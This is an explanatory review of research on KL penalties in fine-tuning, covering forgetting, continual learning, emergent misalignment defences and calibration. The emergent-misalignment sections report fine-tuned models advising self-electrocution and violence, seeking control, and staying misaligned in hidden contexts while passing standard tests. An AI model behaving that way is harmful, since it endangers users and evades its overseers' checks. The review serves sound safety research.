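In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The difference was largest on Countdown. GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the puzzle by 60 points and slightly improved its average on other tasks. SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter model raised puzzle accuracy by 26 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36 points.

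The link between divergence and forgetting was weaker. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, forward KL on the new task had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting. That means an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, compared with 0.71 for the curve Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models.

Part of the weakness comes from pooling different tasks. Divergences on Countdown were often in the hundreds of nats, while some on general knowledge were below 10. After GRPO on Countdown, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a divergence of 71 nats and had forgotten nothing. After SFT on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions, the same model had a divergence of 39 nats and had lost 35 points on other tasks. A developer therefore cannot infer the amount of forgetting from the divergence alone. Within each task, GRPO always had the lowest divergence and the least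 forgetting, but the order of the two SFT methods was less consistent.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) studied models that were learning facts from two collections of documents. One contained 5,000 invented news articles that contradicted what the models knew, and the other contained biomedical texts. For two models, the paper correlated the divergence per token on the training documents with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical ability.

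| Model and documents | Correlation with loss of instruction following | Correlation with loss of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation rests on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. The correlations, some negative and some positive, therefore neither refute nor confirm the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation for any measurement to predict.

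### Five tasks in sequence

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had made retention look too easy. If a dataset is older than the model, similar material may have appeared in pretraining, and the skill may be hard to lose. So they assembled five visual reasoning datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. These were relatively unfamiliar to Qwen3-VL, the family of vision-language models they trained, and the models had plenty of room to improve on them.

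The team trained each model on the five tasks in turn and tested it after every stage on all the tasks learned so far. They ran GRPO both without a KL penalty and with one (β = 0.04) on the current task's prompts. The table gives the mean accuracy over the five tasks, with each task tested right after its own training and again at the end of the sequence.

| Model | Penalty | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | Loss (points) |
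|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.9 |
| 4B | β = 0.04 | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.5 |
| 2B | None | 55.90% | 44.29% | 11.6 |
| 2B | β = 0.04 | 48.82% | 42.32% | 6.5 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered accuracy just after learning by only 0.7. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy just after learning by 7.1 points and final accuracy by 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. This conclusion rests on one order of tasks and two model sizes, because they report no penalised run for the 8-billion-parameter model.

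The penalty looks better in the loss column, where both models lost about 40% to 45% less accuracy with it. But a model that has learned less also has less to lose. On navigation, the smaller model reached 55% without the penalty and then fell to 17%. With the penalty, it reached only 26% and fell to 4%, so it lost fewer points but kept a smaller share of what it had learned.

Navigation also accounts for most of the difference in final accuracy, and therefore determines whether the penalty appears to help or hurt. The 4-billion-parameter model finished at 33% on this task with the penalty and 15% without it, which is below the 21% it scored before training. On the other four tasks, the penalised run was ahead by an average of only 0.3 points for the larger model and 0.7 points for the smaller one.

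Reinforcement learning without the penalty also damaged skills the model had before the sequence. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on a set of outside visual benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO, and to 44.9% after SFT. This agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but GRPO's 6.4-point drop is still substantial. Luo and colleagues do not report results on these benchmarks for the penalised runs.

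### A penalty on the parameters that earlier tasks changed

Their own remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), starts from the divergence in their bound on forgetting, the forward KL on prompts from earlier tasks. Developers may no longer have those prompts because of privacy or cost, so CPO replaces the divergence, in three steps, with a penalty on changes to the model's parameters.

The first step approximates the divergence for small changes. Let θ be the current parameters and θ_old their values after the previous task. At θ = θ_old the divergence is zero and at its minimum, so its slope is also zero. The leading term is then quadratic:

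KL on the earlier task ≈ ½ (θ − θ_old)ᵀ F (θ − θ_old).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the old policy's token probabilities are to each parameter and to pairs of parameters together. A model with billions of parameters has far too many pairs to store, so the researchers keep only the diagonal entries:

KL on the earlier task ≈ ½ Σ F_k (θ_k − θ_old,k)².

F_k is the average squared slope of a token's log-probability with respect to parameter k. The larger F_k is, the more a given change to parameter k disturbs the old behaviour.

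The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between parameters, as the two-parameter model from the previous section shows. Suppose the medical question is the earlier task and "yes" has a probability of 50%. The log-odds are 3a + b, so the Fisher value is 2.25 for a and 0.25 for b. If later training raises both parameters by 0.1, the full matrix gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, which is correct to two decimal places. The diagonal version gives only 0.0125, because it ignores how the two changes reinforce each other.

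Calculating the Fisher values would still require the old prompts and extra computation, so the second step estimates their ranking from how far each parameter moved during the earlier task. Policy-gradient updates use the same slopes as the Fisher values, multiplied by how far each response scored above or below average, so parameters with larger Fisher values tend to move further. In the two-parameter model, training on the medical question moves parameter a three times as far as b. The link is noisier in a large network, because a parameter's movement also depends on how consistently the reward pushes it in one direction.

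The third step protects the parameters that moved most. After each task, CPO adds the top 2.5% in every parameter tensor to a protected set, or the top 10% for the smallest model. While the model learns the next task, the training loss includes

(λ / M) Σ |θ_k − θ_old,k|,

summed over the M protected parameters, with λ = 100. The absolute value matters because a squared penalty charges almost nothing for small changes, so many protected parameters can drift a little at once.

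On the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO reached a final accuracy of 67.32%, compared with 55.93% for GSPO, the GRPO variant it builds on and therefore the fair baseline. Accuracy just after learning was nearly the same, at 69.7% for CPO and 70.1% for GSPO. On navigation, GSPO's accuracy fell from 86% to 43% over the later stages, while CPO's fell from 84% to 74%. CPO's lead over GSPO in final accuracy was similar for the largest model, at 12 points, but only 4 points for the smallest, which still finished with 24% on navigation.

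The choice of parameters mattered, since protecting the same number at random gave 56.15%, hardly better than no protection. A squared penalty on the chosen parameters gave 57.36%. CPO also kept the divergence on earlier tasks' prompts well below GSPO's. These results support targeting the penalty at behaviour on the earlier tasks. However, they include no direct comparison between CPO and a KL penalty under the same algorithm, because the runs with a KL penalty used GRPO.

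### Why the results differ

Luo and colleagues favour the distance between the old and new tasks as the explanation. But subject matter alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tested skills unrelated to the training task, such as common sense after training on chemistry.

The distance from the starting model to a good solution may matter more. Luo and colleagues chose tasks on which their models began with low accuracy, and the smallest model solved under 2% of the navigation problems before training. When correct responses are that rare, even the closest perfect policy is several nats away, so the relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found would predict substantial forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation that used bell curves in place of tasks. Reinforcement learning left the old curve nearly intact when the new one was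 close, but began to forget it as the researchers moved the new one further away.

Some skills may also be more fragile than others. Luo and colleagues tested whether models kept skills learned in a few hundred steps, while most of the benchmarks in the earlier studies tested skills learned in pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning most damaged instruction following, mathematics and programming, the skills that had improved most between the pretrained model and the assistant built from it. In three of their four models, the correlation between a skill's earlier improvement and its later loss was at least 0.83. Fragility cannot be the full explanation, because GRPO also lowered Luo and colleagues' scores on older visual skills.

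The direction of the KL explains little. Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL as their main predictor of forgetting, while GRPO's penalty is meant to limit reverse KL. In the image task, however, forward and reverse KL predicted forgetting almost equally well.

SFT and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also differ in the direction of the KL divergence between the policy and its training target. SFT minimises KL(target || policy), where the target is the distribution that produced the examples. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy || target), where the target is the optimal policy derived earlier. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that, in a two-part model, this difference can determine whether old behaviour survives.

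Let w be the share of the policy's outputs that show the old behaviour. Suppose old and new outputs never overlap, and the model already reproduces each kind perfectly. SFT on new examples then has a divergence of log(1/(1 − w)), which is 0.69 nats at w = 50% and reaches zero only when the old behaviour is gone. For reinforcement learning, the divergence is

w log(w/α) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − α)),

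where α is the share of old behaviour in the target. The minimum is at w = α, so the old behaviour survives.

The theorem depends on a target that already contains the old behaviour. It treats old and new behaviour as two kinds of output from a single distribution. In practice, a user asks for medical advice in one prompt and a navigation route in another, and training on navigation sets no target for the medical prompt. The theorem explains how a penalty can preserve an old way of answering the training prompts, but it doesn't cover prompts left out of training.

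There is more direct experimental evidence that on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy, reduces forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from on-policy data or from GRPO's use of incorrect responses as negative examples. Training only on the model's own correct responses caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on both correct and incorrect responses from other models caused about as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that SFT also caused much less forgetting when they generated fresh examples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. Examples generated only once, from the initial model, did not prevent severe forgetting.

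Even when a model learns from fixed documents, it can be trained towards a target close to its existing behaviour. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave a frozen copy of the model the opening of a document, then trained the model, which did not see that opening, to match the copy's predictions for the next sentence. They chose learning rates that limited the loss of older skills to about 5 points. Under that limit, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 44% of questions about the news articles it was trained on, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning.

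Sampling from the current policy may also explain why adding a penalty often has little effect. If reinforcement learning already finds a solution close to the reference model, most of the remaining divergence may be necessary for the new task. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found similar learning and forgetting except in Llama models trained on instruction following. GRPO caused almost no forgetting in most of these settings, so the penalty had little to prevent. Among the larger models, GRPO's largest loss, 3.4 points, was also in Llama trained on instruction following.

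The 7-point reduction in new-task accuracy for Luo and colleagues' smaller model is harder to explain from the formula. With β = 0.04 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^25, or about 70 billion. A penalty that weak should barely reduce accuracy in the long run. The reduction more likely reflects slower progress within a few hundred steps. Longer training might shrink it, but might also bring back the forgetting.

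The correlations come mostly from runs that differed in method, learning rate and length of training. A higher learning rate can increase both divergence and forgetting, so the two can rise together even if reducing divergence another way would not reduce forgetting. Testing the penalty requires changing only β. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this for SFT, adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 at an unchanged learning rate. They measured instruction following, mathematics and programming across four models and two document collections, and the penalised model scored higher in 14 of the 24 comparisons.

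The penalty's effect varied in both size and direction. For Qwen 2.5 3B trained on the news articles, it almost eliminated a 13-point loss in mathematics but lowered accuracy on questions about the articles by 7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on the biomedical texts, it made the model 4.6 points worse at following instructions. For Qwen 2.5 7B trained on the news articles, mathematics accuracy fell from 50% to 24% without the penalty and to 28% with it. Ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen for retention kept mathematics accuracy at 45%, but accuracy on questions about the articles was 36%, compared with 40% for the penalised model.

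## Does the penalty preserve safe conduct on unrelated questions?

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the model had gained during post-training. Models also learn during post-training to avoid giving harmful advice, so further training might damage their safe conduct too. A KL penalty on the new training data can prevent this only indirectly, by limiting changes that would spread to other prompts.

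### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to get money quickly. This spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow dataset to unrelated prompts is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material.

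Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give a similar example from DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They asked it to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described shooting the person. Of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both runs. Other harmful data can have this effect on much smaller models. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with reinforcement learning as well.

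Emergent misalignment is a hard test for a penalty computed on the training data, because that data contains no everyday questions and the objective therefore has no term for them. On the training prompts, the training loss pushes the model away from the reference while the penalty pulls it back. The model could in principle learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. But *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that broad misalignment requires smaller parameter changes than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution.

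### A penalty computed on the harmful examples

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could stop harmful behavior from spreading to unrelated questions. Each run fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model, with either 7 or 32 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added the KL divergence from the original model, multiplied by β = 0.1, to the usual SFT loss. They computed this penalty on the same harmful examples, so it compared the fine-tuned and original models' token probabilities on responses that neither had written.

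The researchers then asked each model eight general, open-ended questions in three formats, for a total of 24. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also tested the models on held-out questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

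| Model and training data | General, no penalty | General, penalty | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| 7B, legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| 7B, medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| 7B, security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |
| 32B, code | 4.18 | 0.00 | 56.67 | 23.15 |
| 32B, legal | 40.83 | 5.83 | 31.33 | 7.67 |
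| 32B, medical | 35.42 | 2.50 | 64.33 | 37.67 |
| 32B, security | 40.83 | 2.92 | 25.33 | 6.33 |

The penalty reduced misalignment on the general questions by at least 86% in every case. This is strong evidence that a penalty on the training data also protects behavior on other prompts. The protection was incomplete, since the 7B model trained on legal advice with the penalty still gave misaligned answers 2.21% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the original model. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper's comparison of penalty strengths gives 2.96% instead of 2.21% at the same setting, but the penalty's effect is far larger than that difference.

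The penalised models gave incoherent answers less often than the unpenalised ones. After training on legal advice, the 7B model answered the general questions incoherently 22.67% of the time without the penalty and 2.25% with it. This matters because incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so a model could improve its score by producing nonsense.

The penalty also had a larger effect on general questions than on questions in the training domain. For the 7B model trained on medical advice, it reduced the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of about 15 on general questions but only about 2 on medical ones. A likely reason is that the training loss directly rewards harmful medical answers, while harmful answers to general questions are only a side effect.

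The eight general questions are a narrow test. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study chose them after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 chosen in advance. The rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often such models misbehave, though this doesn't explain the difference between models trained with and without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues rescored a subset of their results with GPT-4o, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

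The protection may also be easy to undo. Kaczér and colleagues describe the KL defence as fragile, citing Soligo and colleagues' finding that minimal training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread.

### Less spread or less learning?

The penalty might protect other prompts simply by preventing the model from learning much. Kaczér and colleagues varied β for the 7B model, which gives some evidence on this. The table again shows percentages of misaligned answers.

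| β | Medical data, general | Medical data, in-domain | Legal data, general | Legal data, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 23.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 18.38 | 19.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 2.96 | 9.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

With medical data, β = 0.03 halved misalignment on general questions without reducing it on medical ones. With insecure code, the same setting cut general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54%, while in-domain misalignment barely fell, from 51.60% to 50.23%. A weak penalty can limit the spread of misalignment while largely preserving the behaviour being taught. However, nearly eliminating the spread required a β so large that the model learned little from the legal or medical data.

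Even the results at β = 0.03 do not rule out reduced learning as the cause, because a model can give harmful answers equally often and still fit the training examples less closely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. When they varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset, no schedule gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss.

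Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar pattern over the course of training. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last safe checkpoint. Stopping training early might therefore work as well as a weak penalty, but Kaczér and colleagues did not compare the two.

### The cost to legitimate tasks

Kaczér and colleagues treated in-domain misalignment, such as giving bad medical advice, as a stand-in for whatever a customer wants to teach. By that measure, a penalty of β = 0.1 prevented 31% to 69% of the intended change in the 7B model, depending on the dataset. The researchers also tested harmless tasks, including an operator-swapping task designed to contradict what the model already knew. In this task, the model simplified arithmetic expressions in which the symbols could have new meanings. The easiest tier kept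 the usual meanings, the next swapped addition and multiplication, and the hardest changed all four operations.

| Task | Original model | SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual operators | 40.82% | 37.00% | 48.20% |
| Addition and multiplication exchanged | 0.00% | 30.00% | 0.00% |
| Second-hardest tier | 1.00% | 34.30% | 1.00% |
| All four operations changed | 0.00% | 37.68% | 0.00% |
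| Faroese question answering | 0.00% | 41.60% | 44.55% |

The penalised model learned nothing on the three altered tiers. A calculation for a single token shows why such tasks are difficult. Suppose the training data always contain a particular token, to which the reference model gives probability ρ and the policy π. If the penalty is the reverse KL, as the paper's notation suggests, the loss is

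−log π + β ( π log(π/ρ) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − ρ)) ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log( π/(1 − π) ) = log( ρ/(1 − ρ) ) + 1/(βπ).

With β = 0.1, a token that had a probability of 1% under the reference model reaches 99.6%. A token that started at one in a million reaches only 69%, and one that started at one in 485 million reaches 50%. The penalty therefore limits learning only slightly when the new answer was uncommon, but much more when the model was almost certain of a different answer, as it may be about what a plus sign means. The formula still predicts some learning in that case, so one pass through the data may also have been too short.

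The penalised model had no such difficulty with Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored slightly higher than ordinary SFT, and the gain was probably not noise, since five runs without any defence averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The answers in this task are passages from a supplied text, so the reference model may already have assigned the right words a fairly high probability. A developer therefore cannot predict how much the penalty will reduce performance on a task from how unfamiliar the task looks.

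In reinforcement learning, the model learned less as β increased. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO. Without a penalty, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. It reached 88% with β = 0.1 and 78% with β = 0.3, but with β = 1 it fell from 66% to 61%. This experiment used no harmful data, so it measures how much the penalty hinders reinforcement learning but not how well it preserves safe conduct.

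### Mixing in safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues also tested interleaving, which mixes ordinary instruction-following examples into the harmful data. Unlike the KL penalty, this makes the training objective cover prompts outside the narrow domain. With 5% extra data chosen at random, the 7B model's general misalignment fell to 2.33% after legal training and 4.42% after medical training, and the model learned the training domain almost as well as it did without the extra data. However, its answers were often incoherent, and adding more random data generally made this worse.

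Choosing the extra examples carefully gave better results. The researchers scored each example by how much less likely it was under several deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, then removed refusals, which otherwise dominated the top of the ranking and made the model less coherent. With 5% of this selected data, general misalignment was 0.79% after legal training and 1.48% after medical training. The model still learned the in-domain behaviour and all the operator-swapping tiers.

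The researchers consider this the best method overall, but the larger model's results are more mixed. With 5% selected data, its general misalignment rate was 7.89% after medical training and 5.68% after security training, compared with 2.50% and 2.92% under the KL penalty. With 50% selected data, both rates were below 0.5%.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, however, found that adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough, and had more success using such data to compute a KL penalty. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement over interleaving to the standard test. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes, lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment. The KL results above also come from the standard test, so they may not hold for longer prompts.

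### A penalty on internal features

Kaczér and colleagues also tested LDIFS, a method that penalises the squared distance between the trained model's internal activations and the original model's on the training data. They applied it at every fifth layer and every token. It had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. With LDIFS, the 7B model's general misalignment was 26.75% after legal training and 20.21% after medical training, about the same as with no defence.

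This does not show that preserving internal features is less effective than preserving outputs. LDIFS penalises squared activation distance, while the KL penalty is measured in nats, so equal coefficients do not mean equal strength. Varying the LDIFS coefficient from 0.01 to 1 hardly changed in-domain misalignment either. With a coefficient of 1, the model trained on medical advice still gave harmful medical answers 51.27% of the time under LDIFS, compared with 0.79% under the KL penalty. LDIFS was evidently too weak to restrain even the behaviour it was applied to. A fairer comparison would strengthen it until both methods reduced in-domain learning equally, and then compare their general misalignment.

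LDIFS had worked well in image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on one image dataset at a time. They then trained a simple classifier on its features for each of the other datasets, to see whether the features still distinguished the categories. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, average accuracy on the other datasets fell by 8.7 points without LDIFS and 0.3 points with it. Accuracy on house numbers was 97.5% without LDIFS and 97.0% with it. The penalty used only the house-number images, so its protection extended well beyond the training data. This result is a good reason to test stronger LDIFS settings in language models, although recognising images is very different from avoiding harmful advice.

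### Safe conduct after harmless training

Most developers do not train on harmful advice, so the effects of ordinary training matter more in practice. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, social bias, accepting correction and following instructions.

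Plain SFT moved the models' scores up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and individual scores by as much as 26. The researchers repeated SFT on two of the 3-billion-parameter models with a KL penalty on the training examples. They divided the behavioural tests into smaller parts, giving 112 measurements across the two models and two tasks. They counted a measurement as equivalent to the original if a statistical test showed that it had changed by less than 5 points.

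| β | Average change (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, and the models' internal representations of some concepts also moved back towards the original. The weakest penalty made little difference. At β = 0.1, which nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' 7B model, 27 measurements still shifted. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so they do not establish a generally safe strength.

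The KL penalty also doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. In the full set of models, about as many scores improved after plain SFT as got worse. Elcock and colleagues found that some of the improvements shrank too as β increased. A smaller average change therefore means the model behaves more like the original, but not necessarily more safely.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO changed behaviour less than SFT did, by an average of 1.53 points across the four models. The KL penalty's weight, β, was only 0.005, which suggests that the penalty was not the main reason. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model even without a penalty, and Elcock and colleagues report no GRPO runs without one. GRPO still greatly increased the 8-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate, although it made that model better at resisting attempts to bypass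 its safeguards.

### Harm that an average can hide

In the penalty experiment, a 50-point change in one measurement would add only 0.45 points to the average across all 112 measurements. Even at β = 0.5, the tests established equivalence for only 46 of the 112. The 53 undetermined cases may include changes of more than 5 points that the tests were too imprecise to confirm.

Similarly, models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can behave very differently. Domingues and colleagues found this when they trained eight models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment and tested them for eight kinds of harmful behaviour. They also cite Wang and colleagues' observation that insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice leads them to recommend directly harmful actions. So when the penalty reduces a model's misalignment rate to 2%,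 the rate does not show which of these behaviours remain.

Details of the training data can also distort the measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially appeared to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this recovery depended on differences in response length between the datasets.

A low rate can also hide behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three other defences: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and adding, during training, an instruction to misbehave so that the model associates the behaviour with that instruction. The models could pass the standard test but became broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data or the added instruction. The study did not test a KL penalty. But the penalised 7B model of Kaczér and colleagues still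 gave harmful answers to 36% of medical questions, so it would be useful to test that model on everyday questions written to resemble its medical training data.

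## Why can a model trained with the penalty become overconfident?

A pretrained model's probabilities are a fairly good guide to how far to trust its answers, but further training often makes them less reliable. A KL penalty gives limited protection against this, because a model can become badly overconfident while staying within a fraction of a nat of the reference model, even on the training prompts.

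### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. Researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

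| Questions in group | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 13 percentage points. Overconfidence and underconfidence both add to it. The model's average confidence (81%) exceeds its accuracy (70%) by only 11 points, because underconfidence in the first group offsets some of the overconfidence in the others.

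A model can have a low ECE without being useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question, which is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. So researchers often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At an AUROC of 50%, confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

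Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities of its answers. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

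Alternatively, the model can state its confidence in words, such as "80% sure". The two measurements can differ. For example, a model might give the same answer in 99 of 100 samples and write "60%" after each one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is the better calibrated of the two.

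### How a small divergence can ruin calibration

Suppose each question in a set has two possible answers. The reference model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Suppose also that the reward model scores the top answer 1 point higher than the other, whether or not it is right. The optimum derived earlier multiplies the odds of the top answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, the odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2, and the probability rises to 94.5%.

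The model still prefers the same answer to every question, so the accuracy of its first choice is still 70%. Its ECE, however, has gone from zero to 24.5%. The reverse KL is

0.945 log(0.945/0.70) + 0.055 log(0.055/0.30) ≈ 0.19 nats.

Over a 500-token response, that averages less than 0.0004 nats per token. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of β.

| β | Probability of preferred answer | ECE | Reverse KL (nats) |
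|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.0% | 5.0% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 86.4% | 16.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 24.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 30.0% | 0.36 |

Even complete certainty produces a divergence of only 0.36 nats, so a developer who allows several nats for changes in style and content also leaves room for overconfidence. Keeping the ECE to 5% in this example would require β = 4, which is 40 times the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. That comparison depends on the scale of the rewards.

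Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability of an answer changes by at most 5 percentage points only if the divergence on that question is very small, no more than 0.005 nats.

GRPO's version of the penalty, which acts like forward KL on a single choice, changes the result only moderately. With β = 0.5, the preferred answer would settle at 89% instead of 94.5%.

Stated confidence is just as easy to change. If the reference model writes "9 out of 10" after 30% of its answers, a trained model that writes it after every answer diverges from the reference by 1.2 nats.

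### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It grouped the probabilities the model gave to options A to D and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, so the average gap grew from under 1 percentage point to over 7. The two versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice parts of separate exams. This resembles the calculation above, where calibration gets worse while accuracy stays the same.

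The comparison cannot show what caused the change. OpenAI said that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but it did not disclose how it constructed its training data or the details of its training method, so outsiders cannot tell how strong any KL penalty was. The published plots show only the pretrained model and the finished one, so the change could have happened during SFT, reinforcement learning or both.

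More recent overviews still rely on this result. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report to support its claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

### Repairing calibration after preference training

Xiao and colleagues found larger calibration errors in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with an ECE between 14.22% and 20.10% on multiple-choice questions. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's, because Xiao and colleagues counted only the model's chosen answer, while OpenAI counted all four options.

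Three of the four models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its loss is derived from the same KL-penalised objective that RLHF uses. Xiao and colleagues list the fourth model, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, although its developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning. The four are not a representative sample, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B assistant because its calibration was decent.

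Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training may teach the model to choose the preferred response almost every time. They suggest that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

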